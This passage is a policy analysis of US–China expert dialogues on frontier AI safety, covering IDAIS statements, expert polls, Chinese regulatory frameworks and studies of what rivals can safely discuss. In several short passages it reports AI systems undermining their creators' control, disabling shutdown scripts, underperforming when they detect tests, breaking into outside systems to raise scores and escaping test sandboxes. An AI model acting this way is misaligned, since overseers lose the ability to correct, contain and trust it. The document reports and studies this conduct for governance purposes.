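In Venice, on 5–8 September 2024, the scientists discussed who would enforce such limits. Bengio, Yao, Hinton and Russell signed the resulting statement, as did Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies, a framework for assuring safety, and research on independent verification. Under the framework, set out in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would show their own governments that their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. Countries could enforce common standards by making market access conditional on compliance.

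The Shanghai meeting, on 22–25 July 2025, was about deception. Hinton, Yao and Russell attended with Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted it. The signatories, who included Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Zhu Yibo of the Chinese developer StepFun, warned that some existing systems had already shown the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. According to IDAIS, they wanted governments to require safety evaluations before release and monitoring before and after it. They also proposed an international body to coordinate verifiable red lines, and research into systems that are safe by design.

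The fifth meeting took place in London in 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Russell among the signatories. The signatories predicted that non-state actors with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and that biological misuse would soon follow. They asked states to recognise a common threat and work together to prevent it by better protecting infrastructure, strengthening safeguards on frontier models and expanding the capacity to evaluate them. They treated loss of control as a later challenge and said the trouble in cybersecurity should serve as a warning about it.

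In the first half of 2026, both dialogue series turned to the threat from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminals. The security experts had previously discussed weapons, and the scientists had discussed deception and loss of control. Non-state actors threaten both countries and are not represented at the meetings, so they are easier to discuss than the conduct of either government or its companies.

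### Chips, data and development

The digital economy dialogue is the clearest example of a series focused on other topics. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and its Chinese partner, the China-U.S. Green Fund, hosted the eighth round in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. Participants discussed semiconductors, AI, mobile networks and how to revive official talks, and produced 20 recommendations. These include a joint process for clarifying export licences, common standards for 6G networks, the use of Chinese batteries in American data centres, and shared work on data for training models.

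Three of the 20 recommendations clearly address frontier safety. One is for both countries to promote AI red lines and discuss extreme risks with other states. Another is for official talks on "interoperable" evaluations, which would let each country keep its own rules but use tests whose results the other could understand. The third is for leading AI companies and safety experts to hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control, protected from the pressures of the wider US–China relationship. A fourth recommendation, for a mutual promise not to launch cyberattacks on AI data centres or critical infrastructure, is more about relations between states.

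Three out of 20 is a small share, but the proposal on loss of control is more specific than anything the Brookings and Tsinghua teams have published on the subject. Its authors evidently thought the problem was urgent but should be discussed in another forum.

Development also takes time away from frontier AI safety, and took up half the programme of the Carnegie–CISS dialogue in April 2025. In the June 2026 collection from Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao includes loss of control and biological risks in a long list of subjects for cooperation, along with unemployment, climate forecasting, agriculture, disease warnings and peacekeeping. A dialogue that covered the whole list would have little time for each subject.

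The emphasis on security may partly reflect CISS's speciality as a centre, and not only American rivalry with China. CISS chose the same emphasis for its meetings with European experts, and would probably do so with almost any dialogue partner.

### Topics that the series rarely cover

The table below compares the publications of these series. "Main" means participants devoted a statement, an essay or a group of recommendations to the topic. "Brief" means a definition, a single recommendation or a short passage, and a dash means the topic does not appear. Some of these ratings are borderline.

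| Topic | Brookings–Tsinghua, to 2024 | Brookings–Tsinghua, from 2025 | IDAIS | Digital economy dialogue, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI and conflict between states | Main | Main | – | Brief |
| Chips, telecoms and data | – | Brief | – | Main |
| Development, jobs and industry | – | Brief | – | Main |
| Disinformation and deepfakes | Brief | Main | – | – |
| Misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons | Brief | Main | Main | Brief |
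| Loss of control | – | Brief | Main | Brief |
| Deception by models | – | Brief | Main | – |
| AI that speeds up AI research | – | Brief | Brief | – |
| Shared evaluations | – | Brief | Main | Brief |
| Verification of commitments | – | Brief | Main | – |

Misuse is the only frontier risk that either of the two strictly US–China series has covered at length. The fullest American effort on loss of control was Kelly and colleagues' visit in April 2026, outside any regular AI dialogue. They spoke at two general forums, in Shanghai and Beijing. Beall made a philosophical case for restraint, and Elmgren explained how layers of monitoring could help people supervise systems too complex for them to follow directly. Kelly presented a way to look for early signs of loss of control, adapted from methods intelligence agencies use to anticipate crises.

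Deception deserves more attention than a glossary entry because it affects every safety measure that depends on testing. A model that detects a test may behave well only until the test ends. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie suggested that American and Chinese specialists exchange methods for testing such models, evaluating the risk of losing control of them and building closed environments that can contain them. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he thought these exchanges could improve safety without binding either country to restraints. He made this proposal at a public discussion, and it was not the result of a dialogue.

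The least discussed topic is the use of AI to speed up AI research. If models do more of the work of designing their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before either government has prepared for them. The Brookings glossary lists self-improvement as a possible cause of loss of control, and the Beijing red lines forbid autonomous self-improvement. But a company whose staff directed thousands of AI agents in research might stay within that red line and still advance much faster than its rivals expected. None of these dialogue series has published a proposal for telling the other country about such a speed-up.

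An evaluation tests whether a model is dangerous, whereas verification checks whether a company or country is keeping a promise. The digital economy group proposed work on evaluation but none on verification. In his reply to Chan, O'Hanlon explained that verification is difficult partly because computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that made older weapons easier to monitor. Even the scientists in Venice mostly asked for research into verification methods, which suggests that they thought the existing ones were inadequate.

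### Absent or crowded out

The table shows that some topics are missing or nearly so, but not that other topics displaced them. Showing displacement would require evidence that organisers wanted to discuss a frontier risk, or would otherwise have discussed it, and gave the time to something else.

Session timetables covering several years would be the best evidence of whether the teams cut sessions on topics such as loss of control to make room for others such as nuclear command. The nearest public equivalent is the Munich glossary session of February 2025, where the teams proposed 20 terms but defined only nine, so either time or agreement was limited. Tsinghua CISS does not name the other 11 terms or explain why they were left undefined. It labelled the result "Part I", so the teams may have postponed them.

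The teams' later publications suggest that they added new subjects without dropping the old ones. In February 2026, misuse by non-state actors was one of several important topics, and the Chinese collection that June still included a separate essay on military AI. The teams may have made room by spending less time on each subject or by holding longer meetings.

Funders can also limit an agenda. A foundation that paid only for work on national security could keep frontier safety out, even if the participants wanted to discuss it. Brookings names the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as its dialogue's funders but does not describe their conditions. Berggruen, at least, is unlikely to have kept frontier safety off the agenda, since it helped host the IDAIS meeting in Venice and its president, Dawn Nakagawa, signed the statement on AI safety.

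Organisers could settle whether crowded agendas pushed out frontier safety by recalling which topics they had left out. In their July 2026 conversation, published by Brookings, Hass and Edelman did not mention any frontier topic being dropped. Edelman described work on preventing an unintended war and newer worries about cyber and biological misuse. Xiao blames the lack of progress in official talks on politics, not crowded agendas. She advises governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting, and she wants researchers to be able to attend technical exchanges without fearing later travel problems. Such problems could prevent discussion of any sensitive topic.

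The digital economy group came closest to admitting that its agenda was too full. Its members suggested a separate AI discussion because AI had become so important to both countries, but they wanted it to focus on commercial uses, compatibility between systems, and good business practice on safety and trust. Loss of control might not have received much more time there than in the original dialogue.

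A division of labour would explain the pattern at least as well. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and the founding chair of CISS, signed the IDAIS statements from Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The Tsinghua centre's leaders therefore knew about the scientists' concerns at least 11 months before the Munich glossary session. They may have thought that loss of control was a matter for scientists and their own dialogue should stick to security. Neither team has given this reason publicly, but it doesn't assume that anyone removed a topic from an agenda.

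On this evidence, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published little about frontier risks until 2025 because its founders had set it up for another purpose. The claim that military topics crowded out these risks is still unproven.

### Military AI as a catastrophic risk

Participants in the military dialogues can fairly say they have been discussing catastrophic risk. A nuclear war between the United States and China could meet the very high threshold in the Brookings glossary, though most cyberattacks would not. Keeping AI away from the decision to launch nuclear weapons is an excellent first step toward preventing mass death.

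The subjects also overlap. Xiao warns that one country could mistake a technical failure in an AI system for a deliberate attack and retaliate. The system might be military, but it might also be a commercial model that escaped from its developer and disrupted a power grid in the other country. In either case, officials would need a way to talk quickly, and experts on military crises know a great deal about how such conversations go wrong.

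But the two kinds of risk call for different methods of prevention. Military planners can require an officer's approval before a strike, or keep an unreliable system out of the chain of command. Preventing a frontier model from deceiving its developers or helping to create a pathogen requires testing the model, building safeguards into it and monitoring how customers use it, and most of that work takes place inside companies. A dialogue could cover nuclear command thoroughly without discussing any of this work. Human control over nuclear weapons, the best-known principle to come out of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, would not prevent any of the seven kinds of misuse on Chan's list.

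## Expert polls and stated priorities on each side

An agenda shows what delegates discussed, but not whether they thought it the most important subject or only the easiest. In September 2026, Kimmel published a small poll of American experts, with separate questions about importance and ease. The best evidence of Chinese priorities comes from government documents, experts' public advice and a think tank's ranking of AI risks.

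### Kimmel's poll

Kimmel, now a fellow at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, questioned 13 people. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on Track 2 dialogues or AI safety. Each person scored twelve possible topics for an official AI safety dialogue from 1 to 5 for both feasibility (the chance that government talks could make meaningful progress) and value (how much the topic matters for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

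Both groups thought cooperation on these topics was valuable, but they disagreed about how feasible it was. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 per cent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software, the freely shared code that much of the internet runs on. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

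The former officials have reasons for pessimism. In 2015, Kimmel recalls, the two countries promised not to hack for trade secrets to benefit their companies. The promise depended on proving intent, and nobody could enforce it. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Someone who remembers that episode might give every topic a low score, so these answers partly measure confidence in the Chinese government rather than the difficulty of any particular risk.

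When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats that current or near-future models could make possible;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks specific to non-state actors;
- renewed discussion of nuclear risk.

Apart from nuclear risk, these topics all concern misuse, and they overlap. Biosecurity controls are one way to prevent a biological attack, and non-state actors are the most likely to attempt one with a commercial model. Kimmel thinks these topics did well because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests generally align. Fixing open-source software did not make the list, presumably because respondents thought it less valuable. Loss of control did not make it either, so it ranked fifth at best.

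The ranking may also depend on how Kimmel combined the scores, which the article does not explain. A topic with 2 for feasibility and 5 for value would tie with one scoring 4 and 3 if the scores were added, but would rank below it, with 10 against 12, if they were multiplied. If respondents thought loss of control was very important but hard to negotiate, multiplying would put it at a similar disadvantage.

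Thirteen people are too few for small differences to mean much. If one former official had raised a topic's feasibility from 2 to 4, the former officials' average would have risen by almost 0.3 points. Kimmel found the former officials through professional contacts and the Track 2 group through contacts and referrals, so they may share opinions that a wider sample would not. No Chinese officials took part, so the feasibility scores are partly guesses about how the Chinese government would behave. Some of the twelve topics came from *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, where they had already been selected as suitable.

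The respondents were also judging talks between governments. The organiser of an unofficial dialogue could agree that officials would make no progress on a topic and see that as a good reason to discuss it.

### CAICT's ranking of AI risks

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under China's industry ministry. It helps to write national AI standards and tests Chinese models. In a 58-page report of 24 November 2025, it proposed ranking AI risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology that would cause it. AI Safety in China summarises the result:

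| Priority | Risks | CAICT's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| High | Severe harms from current systems (no examples given) | Severe, likely and already occurring |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Less severe, but likely, with mature technology |
| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence | Very severe, but unlikely soon, with immature technology |
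| Low | Uses still at the proof-of-concept stage, and threats of limited scope | Little harm possible yet |

CAICT therefore gave leaks of customers' data by chatbots priority over loss of control of an AI system, for which it recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Its method favours near-term harms. Ranking risks by their average expected damage could put loss of control near the top, because a disaster a thousand times worse than a data leak and a hundred times less likely would still do ten times as much damage on average.

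Two later incidents also make CAICT's judgement of "unlikely soon" harder to defend, though neither involved the far more capable systems it had in mind. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following month, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the closed environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes both incidents.

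CAICT's tests may be a better guide to its priorities than its rankings, because testing takes staff and money. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding noted in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that by early 2025 its published results covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. Later that year CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models and found that people without expertise could get working attack code from them in 32.7 per cent of attempts. In February 2026 it added loss of control, deception and dangerous misuse to the benchmark, but the tests it announced for the next few months covered only part of the new list, according to AI Safety in China.

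CAICT itself found that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. This is the clearest evidence that the two countries' specialists have focused on different things, though it concerns domestic testing rather than what either side wants to discuss abroad.

The November report also did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse, which ranked high in Kimmel's poll. AI Safety in China found this surprising, since CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed the subject's importance. Other Chinese authorities have raised it. Three days after CAICT's report, the central government published an arms control white paper that warned about AI and dual-use chemicals. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that the AI regulator had flagged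 biological risks as well as loss of control. CAICT's omission is poor evidence of a national view, especially since the think tank answers to the ministry responsible for industry.

### What Chinese experts want the talks to cover

Several prominent Chinese figures asked for talks in the months before the May 2026 summit, according to Concordia AI. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official AI talks to resume. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Just before the summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety.

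The more detailed proposals are modest. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's CISS considered a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic and preferred narrow areas "where interests overlap and risks are clearly shared". She suggested exchanges on evaluation and AI emergency drills that the two countries would run together or in parallel. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the agreement on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and to work out detailed procedures for assessing risk. He considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and thought the two countries should agree on red lines instead.

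Cai Cuihong of Fudan University was more concerned with the terms of the talks. She wanted any exchange of incident reports or testing methods to be mutual, and warned that China would not let the United States subject it to compliance rules written in Washington. She also opposed using AI security as a reason to restrict civilian models, open-source software or scientific exchange, and wanted developing countries to have a voice. She could therefore object to an American proposal to limit publishing the weights of dangerous models, even if she shared the American delegation's fear of terrorists.

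These experts all accept that the talks should cover frontier risks. They agree less on which risk should come first, and much of what they recommend, such as incident reporting, would be useful for almost any of these risks. Their preference for narrow, shared problems is much like Kimmel's advice to start with whatever is most tractable.

None of them was stating government policy, and some are longstanding campaigners for AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Fu Ying and the scientists Andrew Yao and Xue Lan as policy entrepreneurs who helped create the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. They have been trying to move safety up the Chinese agenda, which suggests it was not already at the top. But people with similar views do brief the leadership. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025,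 warned three months later that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape control, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*.

### Loss of control in official Chinese documents

Chinese regulators had begun to write about loss of control before CAICT ranked it. The main texts are three versions of a safety framework from TC260, the country's leading body for AI safety standards, which works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. In September 2024, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out future AI obtaining resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. A year later it made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. A commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing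 concern in the second version about loss of control and abuse of open-source models.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September 2026, eleven days before the White House announced the new official dialogue. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts after users told them to stop, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 also calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risks and warns that AI has begun to improve itself and could develop faster than people can foresee or control, a danger that has hardly come up in the main dialogue series.

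In the same document, however, TC260 names innovation and development as the first priority. It lists loss of control among many other risks, including biased algorithms, poor data labelling and robot accidents. The list also includes supply-chain risks created by countries that use export controls to cut off chips and software, plainly a reference to the United States. A Chinese official could therefore cite the framework to support either a discussion of escaped AI agents or a complaint about American chip policy.

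The framework also does not bind companies. In an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct. In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies had issued more specific guidelines for AI agents. Under these guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

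In Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi also called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". This makes it hard to argue that Chinese officials are unaware of the risk or find it too embarrassing to mention.

They may still reject the remedies that some Americans propose. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Trump also opposed a slowdown and said that China agreed with him. The day before TC260 published its framework, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models could threaten Chinese infrastructure, according to The Straits Times.

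### What quotations can show

People who want to prove that the two countries share a concern often collect quotations. The most careful early collection is Wasil and Durgin's *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). They searched in Chinese for terms such as "artificial general intelligence", "existential risk" and "alignment", ran a similar search in English, and favored officials, senior academics and government advisers.

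Scientists and politicians have expressed similar fears about AI in both countries. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would be catastrophic by default. In the United States, Representative Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore, and four senators warned that AI could help to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The two countries differed mostly on other subjects. For example, China's 2024 standard on generative AI required services to suspend a user who asked for illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row.

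Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and did not try to describe the debate about how likely those risks were. Their method could show that influential people in both countries had voiced these fears by 2024, which was worth establishing when many Americans doubted it, but not how common the fears were. The collection would leave out an official who thought loss of control was science fiction, or a minister who never thought about it. They acknowledged that their selection was subjective and that they could not see private discussions.

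Such collections also tend to feature the same people repeatedly. Of the eight joint US–Chinese statements that Wasil and Durgin quote, five come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Those five are evidence of what the scientists involved believe, but they are not independent evidence that other dialogues would welcome the topic. A newer collection, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), comes from MIRI, an American group that campaigns against developing superintelligence. The scientist Zeng Yi appears in four of its 12 entries. MIRI set out to find signs that China wanted to coordinate, so it had no reason to include the foreign ministry's objections to slowing down.

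Even a sincere quotation about loss of control may mean less than it seems to. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) notes that Chinese literature had no established definition of loss of control in AI. The ordinary word, 失控 (*shīkòng*), can mean either that a machine is malfunctioning or that people can no longer control it. A delivery robot that runs into a wall is out of control in the first sense, but its owner can still switch it off.

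Stating a concern takes little effort, whereas making it a priority requires giving something up. Choices made when time or money is short therefore show priorities better than statements of concern do. At the World Internet Conference in China in November 2025, about 40 Chinese and foreign experts proposed international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and halting the use of risky models. AI Safety in China found that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention its safety. Quoting only the experts would give a very different impression of the conference's priorities.

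### Different priorities or low expectations

This evidence does not show that the two countries rank frontier risks in opposite orders. Loss of control did not make the top four in an American poll, and a Chinese think tank gave it medium-low priority, while experts in both countries put misuse by non-state actors among the most promising subjects for talks. The two sides disagree more about related issues. Chinese writers attach more importance to development, open-source models and relief from export controls, and Chinese testers attach more importance to forbidden content. These differences could take up time on an agenda or derail a meeting, but they do not explain why unofficial dialogues took so long to reach cyber and biological misuse.

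Each side's priorities have also changed. Julian Gewirtz, a former China director at the US National Security Council, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first showed little interest in talks on AI risk but later changed its attitude, and that Trump's team began by dismissing AI safety. A difference in priorities may have mattered more when the older dialogues chose their topics than in 2026.

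Low expectations explain the caution of officials better than that of dialogue organisers. The former officials in Kimmel's poll doubted that governments could make progress on ten of the twelve topics, but the people who work on unofficial dialogues and AI safety were more hopeful about almost all of them. If organisers generally share that optimism, expecting to fail was not why they left frontier risks out. They may not share it, since Kimmel sought out people who already worked on AI safety and not the strategists who make up most dialogues. Low expectations could matter most for loss of control, because it lacks the outside enemy that makes terrorism easy to discuss, and because the most useful conversation would be about the two countries' own models.

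Expectations also depend on what people have already tried. The former officials considered only two topics feasible. Biden and Xi had already reached an agreement on one of them, nuclear risk, in 2024, after experts had discussed it for years. If those experts had spent the same years on methods for controlling advanced models, the former officials might now consider that topic feasible too.

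## Studies of which AI topics rivals can discuss

Secrecy between rivals may also keep frontier risks off the agenda. Two groups of researchers have tried to work out which discussions could leak dangerous knowledge. A third has compared American and Chinese documents to find topics on which the two countries already agree.

### What a conversation can give away

In May 2024, Guest and Williams wrote a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, on topics for Track 2 dialogues. They were concerned about two kinds of leak.

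Proliferation here means spreading knowledge of how to build AI systems with offensive or dual-use abilities. Even sharing safety methods can contribute to it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they rated highly. This makes harmful answers rarer, but it also makes the model more useful to anyone who has it, including a rival's army.

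Unintended capabilities disclosure happens when a rival learns more than a government wants it to know about how advanced the country's AI systems are. A delegate might reveal this deliberately to build trust, or inadvertently while describing ordinary work. If an American mentions that her company has begun testing whether its models can help with cyberattacks, her Chinese counterparts may conclude that the models have become good at it. The Chinese government could then look for weaknesses or, if it had overestimated the Americans, act more boldly.

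Guest and Williams were less sure that disclosure would speed up the race to build powerful AI. They cited two mathematical models of such races. In the older one, more information about rivals makes the race more dangerous. In the newer one, more information does so only if a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning.

For each of seven themes, they asked what people could usefully discuss without drawing on unpublished technical details or secret information about anyone's abilities. They found 18 lower-risk topics, at least two in every theme, and explained what would make each theme riskier.

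| Theme | Example of a safer topic | Example of a riskier topic |
|---|---|---|
| Company practices | Lessons from having outsiders test models before release | How a particular developer checks its models for misuse |
| National regulation | Whether to have one AI regulator or several | Which dangers need regulating first, judging by unreleased models |
| International governance | Red lines and new institutions | Experiments that show which abilities will emerge next |
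| Keeping AI from third parties | When researchers should withhold findings | How companies protect their model weights |
| Routes to disaster | Published research on deceptive models | New problems seen in unreleased models |
| Technical safety methods | Detecting unusual behaviour by an AI system | Better ways to train models with human feedback |
| Evaluations | Tests of whether a model can evade oversight | Tests of whether it can help to build a biological weapon |

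The last row needs some explanation. To measure how dangerous a model could be, testers try to bring out its dangerous abilities with carefully written prompts or extra training. Instructions for a good biological weapons test therefore partly explain how to get a model to help with a biological weapon. By contrast, a rival would have much less use for a model that escapes its own operators. Guest and Williams admit that the distinction is imperfect, since methods for testing whether a model can survive on its own could also help a company build better agents.

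These studies considered only what information might be revealed by discussing the topics on the agenda. A scientist who discusses only published papers could still become a target for spies by attending. The studies also did not settle how much secrecy a government should give up to reduce the risk of accidents.

### Research that rivals could share

Joint research usually requires people to share more than a conversation does. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) begins with precedents, including one from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authority. Both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive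 information about the weapons.

The researchers looked for four risks in AI safety cooperation:

- It could advance the most capable AI in general, including its dangerous abilities.
- It could help a rival to catch up with the leading country.
- Participants could expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in the computer networks they want to protect.
- A partner could use its access to cause harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

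They then rated four areas of research against each risk.

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
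| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule about when a model is too dangerous to release. They did best because drafting them mostly means writing down what everyone already knows. The main difficulty is political, since countries and companies often use international standards to promote their own interests.

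Verification was judged almost as suitable for rivals to discuss, because an inspector can check how much computing power a company used without learning how to build a better model. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of limited resolution. An inspector inside a data centre might still see its security measures, and a partner who helped design the verification system could build in a way to cheat. Developing the system in public and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would make cheating harder.

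Infrastructure includes shared computers and software. A partner could use computers meant for safety research to develop a harmful system, although the other partners might notice. Evaluations are difficult for the reason Guest and Williams gave, and because tests for cyber, chemical or biological dangers require specialist knowledge that governments may want to protect.

None of these ratings is higher than moderate, and the researchers say that rivals need not avoid evaluations or infrastructure. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements and leave out the benefits of cooperation, so a harmless but not very useful topic could do well. This partly explains the good result for verification, since many of the methods barely exist and studying them together is much less sensitive than using them in a rival's data centre would be.

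### Common ground in official texts

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) identifies what the two countries already have in common, rather than what is safe to discuss. In April 2024, the researchers collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company policy papers and reports on new models. They read them in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or governance method each covered. Two of the researchers then separately graded how far the countries agreed on each subject and resolved any differences through discussion.

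| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users who lack information about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
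| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure rules; limits on data or computing power; legal liability; pilot schemes |

From these results they recommended four sets of discussions:

- The two governments should discuss tests for abilities that threaten national security and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state actors, later Bessent's stated aim for the official talks.
- Standards bodies should discuss the reliability and robustness of commercial products, and avoid national security.
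- Companies should work together on labelling AI-generated content, either by admitting Chinese firms to an existing industry coalition or by setting up separate talks with them.
- Track 2 dialogues should discuss newer ideas. Legal experts could compare model registration and rules that apply above a certain amount of computing power, and scientists such as those in IDAIS could study how AI might help with safety research.

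The comparison is only partly between governments, because companies wrote the documents that supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages (48 per cent). Company documents supplied only 22 of the 189 American passages (12 per cent), while executive agencies and the White House supplied 161 (85 per cent). On robustness, for example, the American evidence comes from a federal standards agency, and the Chinese evidence comes from an Alibaba policy paper and an industry report. Agreement between the American government and Alibaba is useful to know about, but Chinese diplomats may not share the company's opinion.

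### What a search for common ground misses

The two subjects with strong agreement in the risk column, reliability and transparency, apply to AI systems in general. A bank would want its loan-approval system to be reliable and transparent even if the system could never threaten anyone's life. Governments had been writing about both subjects for years before frontier models became a concern, so a search of official documents will find plenty about them, but less about newer dangers or anything that one government noticed before the other.

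The choice of categories also affects the result. Siddiqui and colleagues adapted a list of risks from researchers at Georgetown University and added a category for dangerous capabilities. Without it, most frontier risks would have had no category of their own. Even so, weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, and models that copy themselves or evade control shared a single moderate grade, which hides the stronger agreement on weapons. The study found "quite strong" agreement on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but little Chinese concern about persuasion, and much more discussion of self-replication and loss of control in American documents than in Chinese ones.

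They excluded international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. This was a sensible way to avoid diplomatic politeness, but it left out the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, in which both governments acknowledged that misuse or loss of control could be catastrophic. Secrecy may have hidden other evidence, because a government that discovers a dangerous ability in its own models has good reason not to publish anything about it. Someone who reads only public documents could mistake that silence for a lack of interest.

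The documents also go out of date quickly. TC260 removed the mention of chemical and biological weapons from a later draft of its 2024 standard on generative AI, but by September 2025 it had returned to the subject in its safety framework. China Daily quotes the framework's warning that terrorists could use AI to design and make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 also advised developers to keep sensitive material about such weapons out of training data. Anyone repeating the study at the end of 2025 would therefore have found more Chinese writing on biological weapons. The most important American document, the Biden executive order that had supplied much of the evidence, was no longer in force because President Trump had rescinded it.

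Siddiqui and colleagues knew that the topics with the most agreement are not necessarily the most valuable to discuss. Their advice to governments concerns dangerous capabilities, on which agreement was only moderate, and draws on red lines that scientists had already discussed in Track 2 meetings. They left reliability to the standards bodies. The selection effect is therefore stronger in their table than in their recommendations. It may be weaker still in Kimmel's poll, which took some of its topics from an earlier version of the study but asked experts directly how much each topic mattered.

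Track 2 organisers who followed this division of labour literally would discuss model registration and leave biological weapons to officials. But the official talks had stalled when the earlier version came out in January 2025, so perhaps nobody would have discussed biological weapons.

### Testing a model for help with biological weapons

Suppose American and Chinese experts want to discuss how to test whether a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. One common method is an uplift study, which measures how much further people get with the model than without it. Under each of the three approaches, the advice depends on which part of the subject the experts discuss.

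| Part of the subject | Guest and Williams | Bucknall and colleagues | Siddiqui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the danger is real | Safer, if based on published research | Not rated | Quite strong agreement |
| How much access outside testers should have | Safer | Minimal risk, as a protocol | Moderate agreement on outside audits |
| How much help from a model is too much | Safer, as a red line | Minimal risk, as a protocol | Recommended for official talks |
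| The questions, prompts and training used in the test | Riskier | Moderate risk of exposing secrets | The two countries test for different things |

The experts could therefore discuss the danger, the testers' access and the threshold for action, but they should not share the test's contents. Each country could run its own test and tell the other only whether a model had crossed an agreed threshold. Even that result might be sensitive if the model was still secret.

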